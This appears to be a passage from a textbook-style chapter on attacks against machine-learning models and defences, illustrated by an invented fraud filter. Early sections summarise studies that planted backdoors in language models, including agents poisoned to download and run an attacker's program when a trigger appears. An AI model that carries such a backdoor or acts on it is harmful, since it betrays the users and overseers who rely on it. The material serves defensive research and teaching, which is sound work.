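A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger, the planted pattern, appears, unlike poisoning that damages a model in general. For example, the ring could make many payments that end in 37 cents and confirm them as honest. If the next filter learned to pass payments with that ending, its results on the company's usual accuracy tests would hardly change, because few test payments end in 37 cents.

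General damage depends on the poisoned share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares ε of corrupted text and measured the relative rise Δ in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text. The results roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ.

They prove that in a standard smooth model of training, the exponent a would generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length. If a were 0.5, a tenth of the poison would still do about a third of the damage. Either way, adding clean data reduces the harm.

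### How much poison a backdoor needs

For backdoors, the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

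The attack failed with 100 tampered documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets their smaller share of tampered text.

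Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, such as producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the realistic further training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

A follow-up study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), tested a dangerous behaviour and included the later training. The researchers built agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer, with a backdoor that made them download and run a program from the attacker's server. Poisoning with 250 documents failed in all five runs. When the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) issued the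 malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests. On a single try, it issued the command 51% of the time on average.

The trigger in those tests was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on a victim's computer without the attacker's help. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to plant, the 32-try figure fell to 10.5%. One run with the rare string and only 2,500 documents still reached 1.4%.

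These experiments don't establish whether the number of documents alone decides the outcome. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8%, but the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on two and a half times as much text, reached only 0.8%. Dilution in the larger training set might explain the difference, but so might chance, since each figure comes from one run and repeated runs elsewhere in the study varied widely.

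The evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, rather than a fixed share of the data, is stronger in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. The number needed therefore depends on the behaviour and the stage of training, so the invented company cannot assume that its much simpler filter would need hundreds of false reports.

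The NSA guidance, published five months before Souly and colleagues' study, recommends adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. This is reasonable advice against general damage, but it may do very little against a backdoor.

### Poisoning with true records

An attacker doesn't have to write anything false. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, attacked Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with prior beliefs about an unknown quantity θ and updates them with data. Their attacker gives each record xᵢ a weight wᵢ, which is 0 if the attacker deletes the record, 1 if they leave it alone and 2 if they copy it once. The analyst's updated beliefs are then

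p(θ | data, w) ∝ p(θ) · ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | θ)^wᵢ.

The attacker looks for the weights that bring these beliefs closest to the ones they want the analyst to hold, without exceeding a fixed number of changes.

One test used a real trial of small loans to 16,560 businesses in Mexico. In the original data, the loans appeared to reduce profits by 4.71 on average, with a 95% interval that just included zero. After 20 deletions and copies, the estimate was a gain of 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43, so a policymaker would probably have expanded the programme instead of dropping it. The original result was presumably easier to reverse because it was uncertain. The attack can also be selective. In a model of Boston house prices, changing about 7% of the records cut the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8 and left the effect of a house's age almost unchanged.

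Carreau and colleagues assume a white-box attacker. Few outsiders would know enough about the model, but an employee of the invented company might. If the employee deleted 20 well-chosen theft reports, the remaining training records would all still be true.

### Provenance records and signatures

The first safeguard is to record where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. The NSA guidance recommends computing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, when the data arrives. The organisation then signs the data digitally and keeps it in an append-only database, where each correction is added as a new signed entry and the original entry remains. If the database fails its check before a training run, the organisation should stop the run and look for the change.

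These records would expose the employee's deletions unless the employee could also rewrite the ledger. Hashes also defeat split-view poisoning if the people who compiled the list of addresses recorded a hash of each original item and users discard any download that doesn't match. The company can also hash the finished filter to detect altered weights.

A signature doesn't show that a record was true when it arrived. The ledger would accurately record the ring's false confirmations as reports from 30 real accounts. Once investigators caught the ring, though, the company could use the ledger to find and remove every report from those accounts, then retrain. Pages from a general web crawl may have no trusted original to compare against, since honest pages change all the time. For downloaded models, the guidance suggests asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no known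 compromised data, but that certificate can't rule out poison the developer missed.

### Limits on each contributor

The next safeguard limits how much any one source can add. For crawled data, the NSA guidance suggests requiring agreement between sources. For example, a developer might use a caption for an image only if the same caption appears with that image on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them.

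The invented company could limit how many confirmations it accepts from each account. This would stop one account from filing hundreds, but it would hardly have affected the known ring, which had 30 accounts and filed only 12 false confirmations. A limit per shop might work better, because the ring wants the filter to pass payments to shops the ring controls. If the company used at most five confirmations per shop, a ring with two shops could add only ten. But large honest shops would also lose most of their confirmations, so the filter would learn less about them.

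### Checks for outliers and duplicates

Outlier checks flag records that differ sharply from the rest, and duplicate checks flag exact or near copies. They catch careless attackers, such as one who files the same report from 50 accounts or fills web pages with gibberish.

Filters are much weaker against poison that looks ordinary. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, the filters kept 5.5% of pages with malicious comments and 7.2% of pages with the original comments, but the difference was not significant. The filters removed low-quality pages and showed no sign of detecting poison. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference. Rewriting the text with a language model before training removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

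The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that an attack can be both stealthy and effective. Documents that demonstrated the malicious behaviour as a conversation, in a format that a filter could look for, had a success rate of only 3.2% with the file-path trigger. The 92.7% success rate came from ordinary-looking prose that presented the behaviour as a fact about how systems work.

Removing duplicates would undo the copying in Carreau and colleagues' attack but not the deletions. It would also discard genuine repeats, such as two identical bus fares on the same day.

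### Trusted reference data and backdoor tests

The company can also judge new data by their effect on the filter. It trains one version of the filter with a new batch of reports and one without, then compares their errors on a reference set of payments that investigators have checked by hand. If the batch makes the filter clearly worse, the company keeps it out of training until someone has examined it.

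This test catches batches that do general damage. It has trouble detecting small effects, because in a set of 500 payments one changed decision moves the error rate by 0.2 percentage points. It will also miss a backdoor unless the set includes the trigger. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks, and the clean model of that size averaged 58.3%, so the scores did not reveal the poisoning.

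Backdoor tests search for the trigger directly. The company could take payments that the filter holds, change one feature at a time, and see whether some value makes nearly all of them pass. That would find the 37-cent trigger. A trigger that combines features is harder to find, since three features with 100 possible values each give a million combinations.

A defender with access to a model's weights can search for triggers more efficiently. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested language models whose triggers required one to ten strings to appear together. The defender could reconstruct triggers of moderate complexity, but some nine-string runs and most ten-string runs fell short even with 10,000 examples. A customer who only rents access to a model cannot use this method. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that tests that only queried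 the finished model rarely revealed its planted behaviour, while screening the training data flagged some of the poisoned examples.

### Partition and vote

All these checks can miss poison, so it is useful to limit the damage from whatever gets through. The NSA guidance suggests combining several models, because poison may mislead only some of them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a guarantee. With 100 models, their method works as follows:

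1. Assign each record to one of 100 parts by a hash of the record itself, so that adding or removing other records can never move it.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed order and fixed random numbers, so that the same data always produce the same model.
3. Let the 100 models vote on each new case.

An inserted or removed record affects one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 70 models vote to hold a payment and 30 to pass it. Each vote that switches sides narrows the gap by two. After 19 switches the vote is 51 to 49 and the company still holds the payment. A twentieth could make it 50 to 50, and the result would depend on the rule for ties. If n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the number of changes that cannot alter the result is

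⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. The brackets mean rounding down. An altered record counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion, so 19 changes cover only nine altered records.

The guarantee also applies to poison already in the data. If up to 19 of the company's training records are false insertions, the vote would have had the same winner without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee covers backdoors too, as long as the trigger does not cause errors in models trained on clean data.

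The number of changes a vote can withstand differs for each payment. A vote of 55 to 45 can withstand only four, and well-disguised frauds are likely to produce close votes. A vote that can withstand 19 changes could withstand the 12 false confirmations the company knows about, but not the 100 or so it estimates for the year.

The method also costs accuracy, because each model learns from a small fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images:

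| Parts | Accuracy on clean data | Changes that at least half of test images withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 44.52% | none (accuracy is below 50%) |

More parts allow larger margins in principle, but here the individual models became so weak that the margins shrank. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from few examples, so with 1,200 parts the ensemble still classified 95.85% of them correctly. Its predictions for at least half of the test images withstood 448 changes to the training data.

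Fraud is closer to the difficult case because it is rare. If the company divided its 60 known thefts at random among 100 models, about 55 would have none in their training data.

Levine and Feizi lose less accuracy with a second version, in which every model learns from all the images but is given the labels only for its own part. With 1,000 parts, it classified 89.02% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and for half of the images the classification stayed correct despite 392 changed labels. This version protects only against false labels on genuine data, so it would not protect the invented company from the ring, which makes the payments as well as the reports.

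Later work has improved the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger guarantees by using each record in several models in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if its unproven conjecture is right and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible. Both methods are prohibitively expensive for large language models. The guarantee covers at most half as many inserted documents as there are models, so a developer would have to train at least 500 models on separate parts of the data to guarantee robustness against 250 inserted documents.

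## Training the model to withstand attacks

Clean training data won't stop a thief who disguises a fraudulent payment to get it past the trained filter. To prepare for this, the hypothetical company can disguise some known frauds itself, label them as fraud and add them to the training set. Training a model on inputs altered by simulated attacks is called adversarial training.

### Training against the worst case

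Ordinary training searches for the parameters β that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training searches for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered every example as harmfully as possible within a limit. Rios Insua and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

min_β E[ max L(x + δ, y; β), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Here δ is the attacker's change to input x, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, ε is the limit on that size, and E is the average over examples. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. This is a Stackelberg game in which the attacker sees the finished model and gains exactly what the defender loses.

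Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network in a reasonable time, so developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent. One round of training goes like this:

1. Start from a training example x with its true label y.
2. Calculate, for each feature, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in the harmful direction.
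4. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the model's parameters on the altered example with its true label.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each step of the attack is

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y; β)) ).

Suppose a simplified version of the invented filter uses two features, the amount and how unusual the recipient is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 4 × amount + 2 × recipient − 3. A fraudulent payment at (0.80, 0.50) scores 0.77. The attack changes each feature in steps of 0.06, up to a total limit of 0.10. Lowering either feature lowers the score, which increases the loss on a fraud, so the first step moves the payment to (0.74, 0.44), where it scores 0.70. The second step moves it to (0.68, 0.38), which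 is outside the limit, so the projection moves it back to (0.70, 0.40), where it scores 0.65.

The filter now trains on this disguised payment with the label "fraud". With a learning rate of 0.5, one update raises the payment's score from 0.65 to 0.71, but it also raises the score of an honest payment at (0.40, 0.30) from 0.31 to 0.37. Honest payments in the training set will push the scores down again, so training has to balance catching disguised frauds against letting honest payments through.

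The harmful direction never changes in this simple filter, so a single step of 0.10 would have found the worst case. In a neural network, the direction can change after every step, so the attack needs several small steps. The four image classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step attacks and tested with 100-step attacks. Rios Insua and colleagues cite an argument that projected gradient descent is the strongest attack that uses only gradients, but they also cite evidence that training against it doesn't fully protect a neural network.

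### What the limit assumes

Image researchers usually apply the same limit to how much an attacker can change each pixel. At a limit of 4/255, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 4. The attacker can change the whole picture, but only slightly, and the limit must be small enough that the true class stays the same. Such a limit makes sense if the attacker wants the picture to look untouched, but it doesn't cover a conspicuous sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a lot. Rios Insua and colleagues mention calls to replace such limits with more realistic models of attack.

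The limit fits payments even less well. A thief can halve an amount but can't change the account's age, and doesn't care whether the new payment resembles the old one. The company would do better to list the changes thieves can make and search among those. It should also leave honest payments unaltered in training, because honest customers have no reason to disguise them.

### Randomised smoothing

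An adversarially trained model may still fail against an attack that nobody tried. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one whose answer provably stays the same for every change to the input up to a certain size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses a version in which the defender makes many copies of an input and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The original model classifies every copy, and the new classifier's answer is the most common class.

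Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. The answer then can't change as long as the attacker moves the input by a straight-line distance of less than

R = (σ/2) · [z(p_A) − z(p_B)].

For example, suppose there are two classes, σ is 0.5, and 99% of the noisy copies fall into one class. Then R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If only 80% fall into that class, R drops to 0.42. In an image, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

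The guarantee works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier is the most fragile for a given p_A, and how far the cloud must move before that classifier's majority changes. Their result assumes nothing about the original model, and nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

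The defender can't calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability, and a large radius requires a large sample. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the largest radius the defender can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies, it is about 3.8σ. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per photograph.

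Noise also makes inputs harder to classify. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a model with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of clean photographs correctly, and the correct answer was certified up to a distance of 0.5 for 49%. With σ = 1, accuracy on clean photographs fell to 44%, and the correct answer was certified up to a distance of 3 for 12%.

Newer methods have since surpassed those scores. Many use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that works by removing noise, to clean the picture before an existing classifier labels it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. They improved the results by training the classifier on the noise it handled worst, which is adversarial training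 inside a smoothed model. Lei, Berner and colleagues combined the two models into one in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025). On ImageNet this raised certified accuracy by 5.3% on average over the diffusion-based methods and cut the computation needed for predictions by a factor of 85.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images against changes that add up to 3.0 across all features, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table. The method treats the network as roughly linear near each input, so its certificates presumably depend on how good that approximation is.

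The guarantee means only that the answer won't change, so the answer may still be wrong. It also suits some data better than others, since the company could add noise to the amount of a payment but couldn't sensibly add a little noise to the identity of a device. A thief who halves the amount may also move the payment well outside the certified distance.

### Training on forecast attacks

Projected gradient descent assumes an attacker who knows the model and makes the most harmful change within the limit. Gallego and colleagues instead train on attacks sampled from a forecast, much as the company sampled imaginary fraudsters to forecast their choices. They also have a method that runs during operation and infers what a suspicious input looked like before the attack, but it is too slow for images. For large problems they simulate attacks during training instead, because simulating what an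 attacker would do to a known input is easier than working backwards from an altered one. They kept both methods in the 2024 journal version.

The training method has four steps:

1. Draw the strength of the attack from a distribution, such as a beta distribution stretched over a plausible range. Draw the number of steps from a Poisson distribution, which gives whole numbers scattered around an average.
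2. Keep several versions of the model with different parameters, because the attacker doesn't know the exact ones.
3. Attack each version for the chosen number of steps, and add random noise at every step so that repeated attacks on one example end in different places.
4. Update each version on the original and altered examples. Add noise to these updates too, so that the versions represent a range of plausible parameters instead of one best guess.

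A defender who is unsure which method the attacker will use can also choose the method at random during training. In operation, the defender averages the versions' predictions and does not have to simulate any attacks.

For an original example x and its altered version x′, training tries to maximise

log p(y | x, β) + log p(y | x′, β) − |f(x) − f(x′)| − |log p(x | β) − log p(x′ | β)|.

The first term rewards the model for giving the true class a high probability on the original example, and the second does the same for the altered one. The third penalizes changes in f, the raw scores the model computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. The fourth penalizes the model for treating the altered input as more or less typical than the original. Gallego and colleagues define p(x | β), the probability of the input itself, as the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores divided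 by a constant. The constant is usually impossible to calculate, but it cancels in the subtraction.

Suppose the invented filter gives a fraudulent payment raw scores of 1 for "honest" and 3 for "fraud", and a disguise changes them to 2 and 2.5. If the changes in the raw scores are added up, the four terms are −0.13, −0.47, −1.5 and −0.15. The filter labels the payment "fraud" both times, but most of the points it loses come from the change in its raw scores. If the third term reaches zero, so does the fourth, because the typicality of an input depends only on its raw scores. The fourth term mainly adds a further penalty for changes that raise or lower all the scores together.

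Gallego and colleagues tested the method on the MNIST digits, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units for five passes through the data. They compared no defence, ordinary adversarial training and their own method under two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, at a range of strengths. Their method kept accuracy substantially higher under both attacks.

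They also measured an energy gap, the average difference in −log p(x) between clean test images and the same images after projected gradient descent. The gap was 2.204 without a defence, 1.763 with adversarial training and 0.070 with their method. It measures how differently the network rates the typicality of clean and attacked images, not how accurately it classifies them. A network that gave every image identical scores would have a gap of zero and get about 90% of the digits wrong. The fourth term in their method also trains directly for a small gap, so the 0.070 confirms that the training did what they intended. The accuracy curves are better evidence of robustness, although digits are an easy problem and both test attacks resemble the ones in training.

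The company could randomly choose how many smaller payments a thief splits a large one into, and whether the thief waits for a more ordinary hour. It would discard combinations that leave the thief with no profit. Making 20 disguised versions of each of its 60 known thefts would give it 1,200 extra examples. But these would all be variations on the same 60 thefts, so they would do little to help the model detect thieves who work in other ways.

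### A bound on the risk without test data

Smoothing guarantees an answer for one input at a time. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the probability that an attack could succeed on a new case. Its main example is a model that predicts a number with a band around it. The user specifies a region around each data point that contains everything an attacker could turn that point into. The model fails on a case if any part of the region lies outside the band.

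A region contains infinitely many points, so the method trains on only a few from each. It then counts the training cases that have part of their region outside the band or a training point exactly on the band's edge. The cases on the edge count because they determined where the band went, and a band that fits its training data too closely will do worse on new data. If s of N cases meet either condition, the risk is near s/N, and a theorem gives lower and upper bounds on it at any confidence level the user chooses. This requires no separate test data or knowledge of the distribution that produced the cases.

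In a synthetic example with 500 cases, ordinary training gave s = 24 and, with 99.99% confidence, a risk between 1.6% and 11%. Training on altered points made the band 13% wider but reduced s to 7, which put the risk between 0 and 5.5% at the same confidence.

The other experiment used NASA data from a small remotely piloted aircraft that flew into stalls on purpose. Campi and colleagues trained on 1,350 measurements from 12 flights and tested on four other flights. For the ordinary model, the bounds on the risk were 4.8% and 12.0%, and the estimate from the test flights was 7.6%. For the robust model, whose band was 18% wider, the bounds were 0.2% and 2.9%, and the estimate was 1.4%. Both estimates fall within the bounds, but the check is rough because Campi and colleagues couldn't tell which measurements from different flights belonged together. They instead multiplied the observed error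 rate by four and hoped that two opposite errors would roughly cancel. The experiment also used natural differences between flights in place of an attack.

The theorem assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution and that, for a given input, the outputs aren't concentrated on single values. It also applies to other models that learn by convex optimisation, where any local minimum is the best solution overall, but not to ordinary neural networks. It doesn't cover changes outside the region the user specified.

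A bound on all cases can also mislead when attacks are rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a 3% bound over all payments could hold even if the model missed every disguised fraud. The company would have to calculate the bound for frauds alone, and 60 examples would give a wide interval.

### The price of robustness

Models trained to withstand attacks usually make more mistakes than ordinary models on inputs that haven't been attacked. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each of three image datasets. Robust accuracy is accuracy under attack, with perturbations limited to 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

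| Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All three robust models date from 2024, the latest year in Bunzel's data. The best ordinary models often have a different design, so the table overstates the loss of accuracy due to robustness itself. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the collection and the kind of limit. This loss seems to be shrinking. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024.

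The forecast helps the company decide whether robust training is worth its cost. The earlier figures for the invented company imply that each successful evasion costs it $20,000. Suppose robust training cuts the success rate from 60% to 40%, which saves $4,000 per attempt. The company handles a million payments a year, and wrongly holding a legitimate one costs $10. If the robust filter wrongly holds an extra 0.5% of payments, it costs $50,000 a year and breaks even at 12.5 attempts a year. If it holds an extra 5%, it costs $500,000 and breaks even at 125. The company's estimated 67 thefts a year imply about 112 attempts, so robust training would save it about $400,000 a year in the first case and lose it about $50,000 in the second.

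Adversarial training also takes more computation. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with a three-step attack takes about four times as much computation. Keeping five versions of the model, as the forecast-based method might, would raise that to about 20 times. Strong test attacks take even more computation per example. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes that producing one altered image takes dozens of passes, and tests on only a quarter of the CIFAR images to save computation.

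A model can also overfit to the attacks in its training. Hedayatnia and colleagues warn that exposing a classifier to specific attacks often fails to protect it against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) argues that a test with one kind of limit can hide serious failures under another, so it tests models under several. If the company trains only on split payments, the filter may learn to hold any series of small payments. It would then hold payments from customers who buy a sofa in instalments and miss a thief who imitates the account owner's usual shopping. Arce and colleagues found that training on a distribution of attacks can protect against different ones, but the company should check this on its own data. It could leave one kind of disguise out of training and see how well the filter catches it.

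### Testing with adaptive attacks

A model can do well in a test just because the attack didn't suit it, as with the detector of malicious PDF files. Suppose the invented filter rounds every amount to the nearest $100 before scoring it. A tiny change in the amount then almost never changes the score, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent leaves the amount where it was. The attack would never work in the test, although a thief might get past the filter just by trying $100 less.

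An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Against this filter, an attacker would ignore the rounding when calculating whether to raise or lower the amount, then restore the rounding to check whether the disguise works. Evaluations need adaptive attacks because stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed robust, as Cohen and colleagues point out.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the usual advice as using adaptive attacks, using several different kinds, and checking that each has run long enough to stop improving. It uses AutoAttack, a package of three different gradient-based attacks and one black-box attack, Square Attack, all with fixed settings. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the current standard for the RobustBench leaderboard, which makes models' scores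 easier to compare. But because its settings are fixed, AutoAttack can't adapt to a new defence. For example, an adaptive attack on the forecast-based method would follow the gradient of the averaged prediction, because an attack on one version of the model might not fool the others.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack together give a range for a model's true robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that accuracy under AutoAttack can't be lower than certified accuracy, since no attack within the limit can change a certified answer. If a method certifies 50% of answers as correct and 70% survive the attacks, the true figure for that limit is between 50% and 70%. Better attacks or proofs can narrow this range.

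The company has no such proof for its filter, so it has to rely on good attacks to test it. It should tell its testers how it trained the filter and which disguises it simulated, then ask them to find payments that still get through. The testers should work within the limits that real thieves face, including how many accounts they can lose. If they succeed, the company can add their disguises to the training set.

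## Protecting the system while it runs

Robust training prepares the filter for disguises that the company thought of beforehand. Once the filter is in service, the company sees only the payment that arrives, which a thief may have altered. The company can try to infer what the payment looked like before the alteration and score that version instead. It can also add safeguards outside the filter that limit how often attackers can try and how much they gain if they succeed.

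### Inferring the original input

Let X be the original payment and X′ the payment that arrives. An ordinary classifier sees x′ and calculates p(y | X = x′), as if nobody had changed anything. As Gallego's thesis, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), explains, a classifier that allows for an attacker should use p(y | X′ = x′). Naveiro approximates this by averaging the ordinary classifier's predictions over the possible originals:

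p(y | x′) ≈ Σ_x p(y | x) p(x | x′).

Here p(x | x′) is the probability that the original was x, given that x′ arrived. It has no simple formula, because it depends on what attackers want and believe. Gallego and colleagues estimate it with approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates many attacks and keeps the ones that end close to what the defender observed:

1. Draw an original x from a model of clean data.
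2. Draw its class from the ordinary classifier's probabilities for x.
3. If the class is "honest", leave x alone. If it is "fraud", draw an imaginary attacker's beliefs, as in the company's forecast, and make the change that this attacker would choose.
4. Compare the result with the payment that arrived. If they are close enough, keep x. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat until there are enough originals, then average the classifier's predictions for them.

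Suppose the invented company simulates 1,000 night-time payments to new recipients, which differ only in whether the amount is large or small. Of the 900 small ones, 2% are fraudulent, and of the 100 large ones, 30% are. Simulated fraudsters with a large payment make it small 80% of the time. A small payment now arrives. It matches the 900 payments that were always small and 24 frauds that started out large, so the average prediction is

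(900 × 0.02 + 24 × 0.30) / 924 ≈ 2.7%.

An ordinary classifier would have said 2.0%.

Even 2.7% is too low. Honest customers don't disguise their payments in this simulation, so all 24 altered payments are frauds, but the average treats each as only 30% likely to be fraud. If the company also kept the class it drew in step 2, it would count 18 + 24 = 42 frauds among the 924 matches, or 4.5%. The approximation loses this information because it assumes the class depends only on the original. The thesis has a separate method for classifiers that model how each class produces its data, such as naive Bayes. That method avoids the problem because it considers altered originals only for the malicious class.

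### A test on spam

Naveiro and co-workers tested the method on 4,601 emails, of which 39.4% were spam. The attacker could change up to two words in each spam message. Naveiro's slides add the accuracies with protection to the earlier figures for clean and attacked mail:

| Classifier | Clean mail | Attacked, unprotected | Attacked, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.1% | 77.4% | 92.4% |
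| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 68.1% | 91.7% |
| Neural network | 90.5% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 66.3% | 82.0% |

*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the same figures for clean and unprotected mail. A filter that let every message through would have scored 60.6%, so the unprotected random forest was hardly better than no filter. Protection recovered nearly all the lost accuracy for logistic regression, just over half for the random forest and a third for the neural network. Naive Bayes was more accurate under attack with protection than on clean mail without it. The researchers attribute this to the regularising effect of allowing for an attacker, which stops the classifier from relying too heavily on quirks of its training data.

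The attacked test set includes legitimate mail, which the attacker did not change, so the last column reflects false alarms, but it doesn't show how the protected classifiers handle undisguised spam.

The test also favours the defender because the researchers centred the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's beliefs on the simulated attacker's true values. If the attacker believed it had a 50% chance of being caught, the defender's distribution had an average of 50% and a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A real company would have to guess the average too. If fraudsters disguised large payments only 20% of the time instead of 80%, the true risk in the night-time example would be 2.6%, and a company that estimated it at 4.5% would hold too many honest payments.

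The same group tried protecting two of these classifiers during training instead. On attacked mail, logistic regression then reached 94.6% and the neural network 96.0%. The researchers had also changed how they fitted the models, so these results aren't exactly comparable with those in the table, but the neural network's 15-point gain is too large to ignore.

### The cost of many features

Each email in the spam test had 54 word features. If the attacker can change at most one, an email has only 55 possible originals, and with up to two changes it has 1,486. If the attacker can change any number of them, it has 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion. The number for images is far larger.

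Simulation avoids listing all the originals, but most simulated inputs look nothing like the one that arrived. Suppose that each of 54 features is independently present or absent with equal probability, and that the defender accepts a simulated email if it differs in at most one of them. The defender would need about 330 trillion simulations for each match. In the spam test, the researchers compared only the 11 most informative features. Under the same assumptions, that would take about 170 simulations per match, or 3,400 for the 20 matches they used per email. Real words don't fit these assumptions, and common patterns match more easily, but most simulated emails still fail to match. Comparing only 11 features also discards any evidence of tampering in the other 43.

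In each simulated attack, the computer must also work out which change the attacker would prefer. A payment company that has to answer within a second could hardly do this thousands of times for every payment, so it would have to reserve the method for a small share of them. It should choose payments that a likely disguise could have produced, such as several medium-sized transfers in place of one large one. Choosing payments with high scores would miss well-disguised attacks, since a good disguise lowers the score.

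The method does have one advantage over robust training. If investigators learn that fraudsters have started altering the hour instead of the amount, the company can change the attacker model the same day without retraining the filter.

### Attacks on Bayesian predictions

A Bayesian model averages over many plausible parameter values and gives a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. An operator can use that measure to decide which cases a person should check. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) show that an attacker can manipulate both the prediction and the uncertainty.

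Their attacker chooses a target G* for some quantity g, such as the predicted price of a house, and looks for the altered input that solves

min (E[g(x′, y)] − G*)², over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

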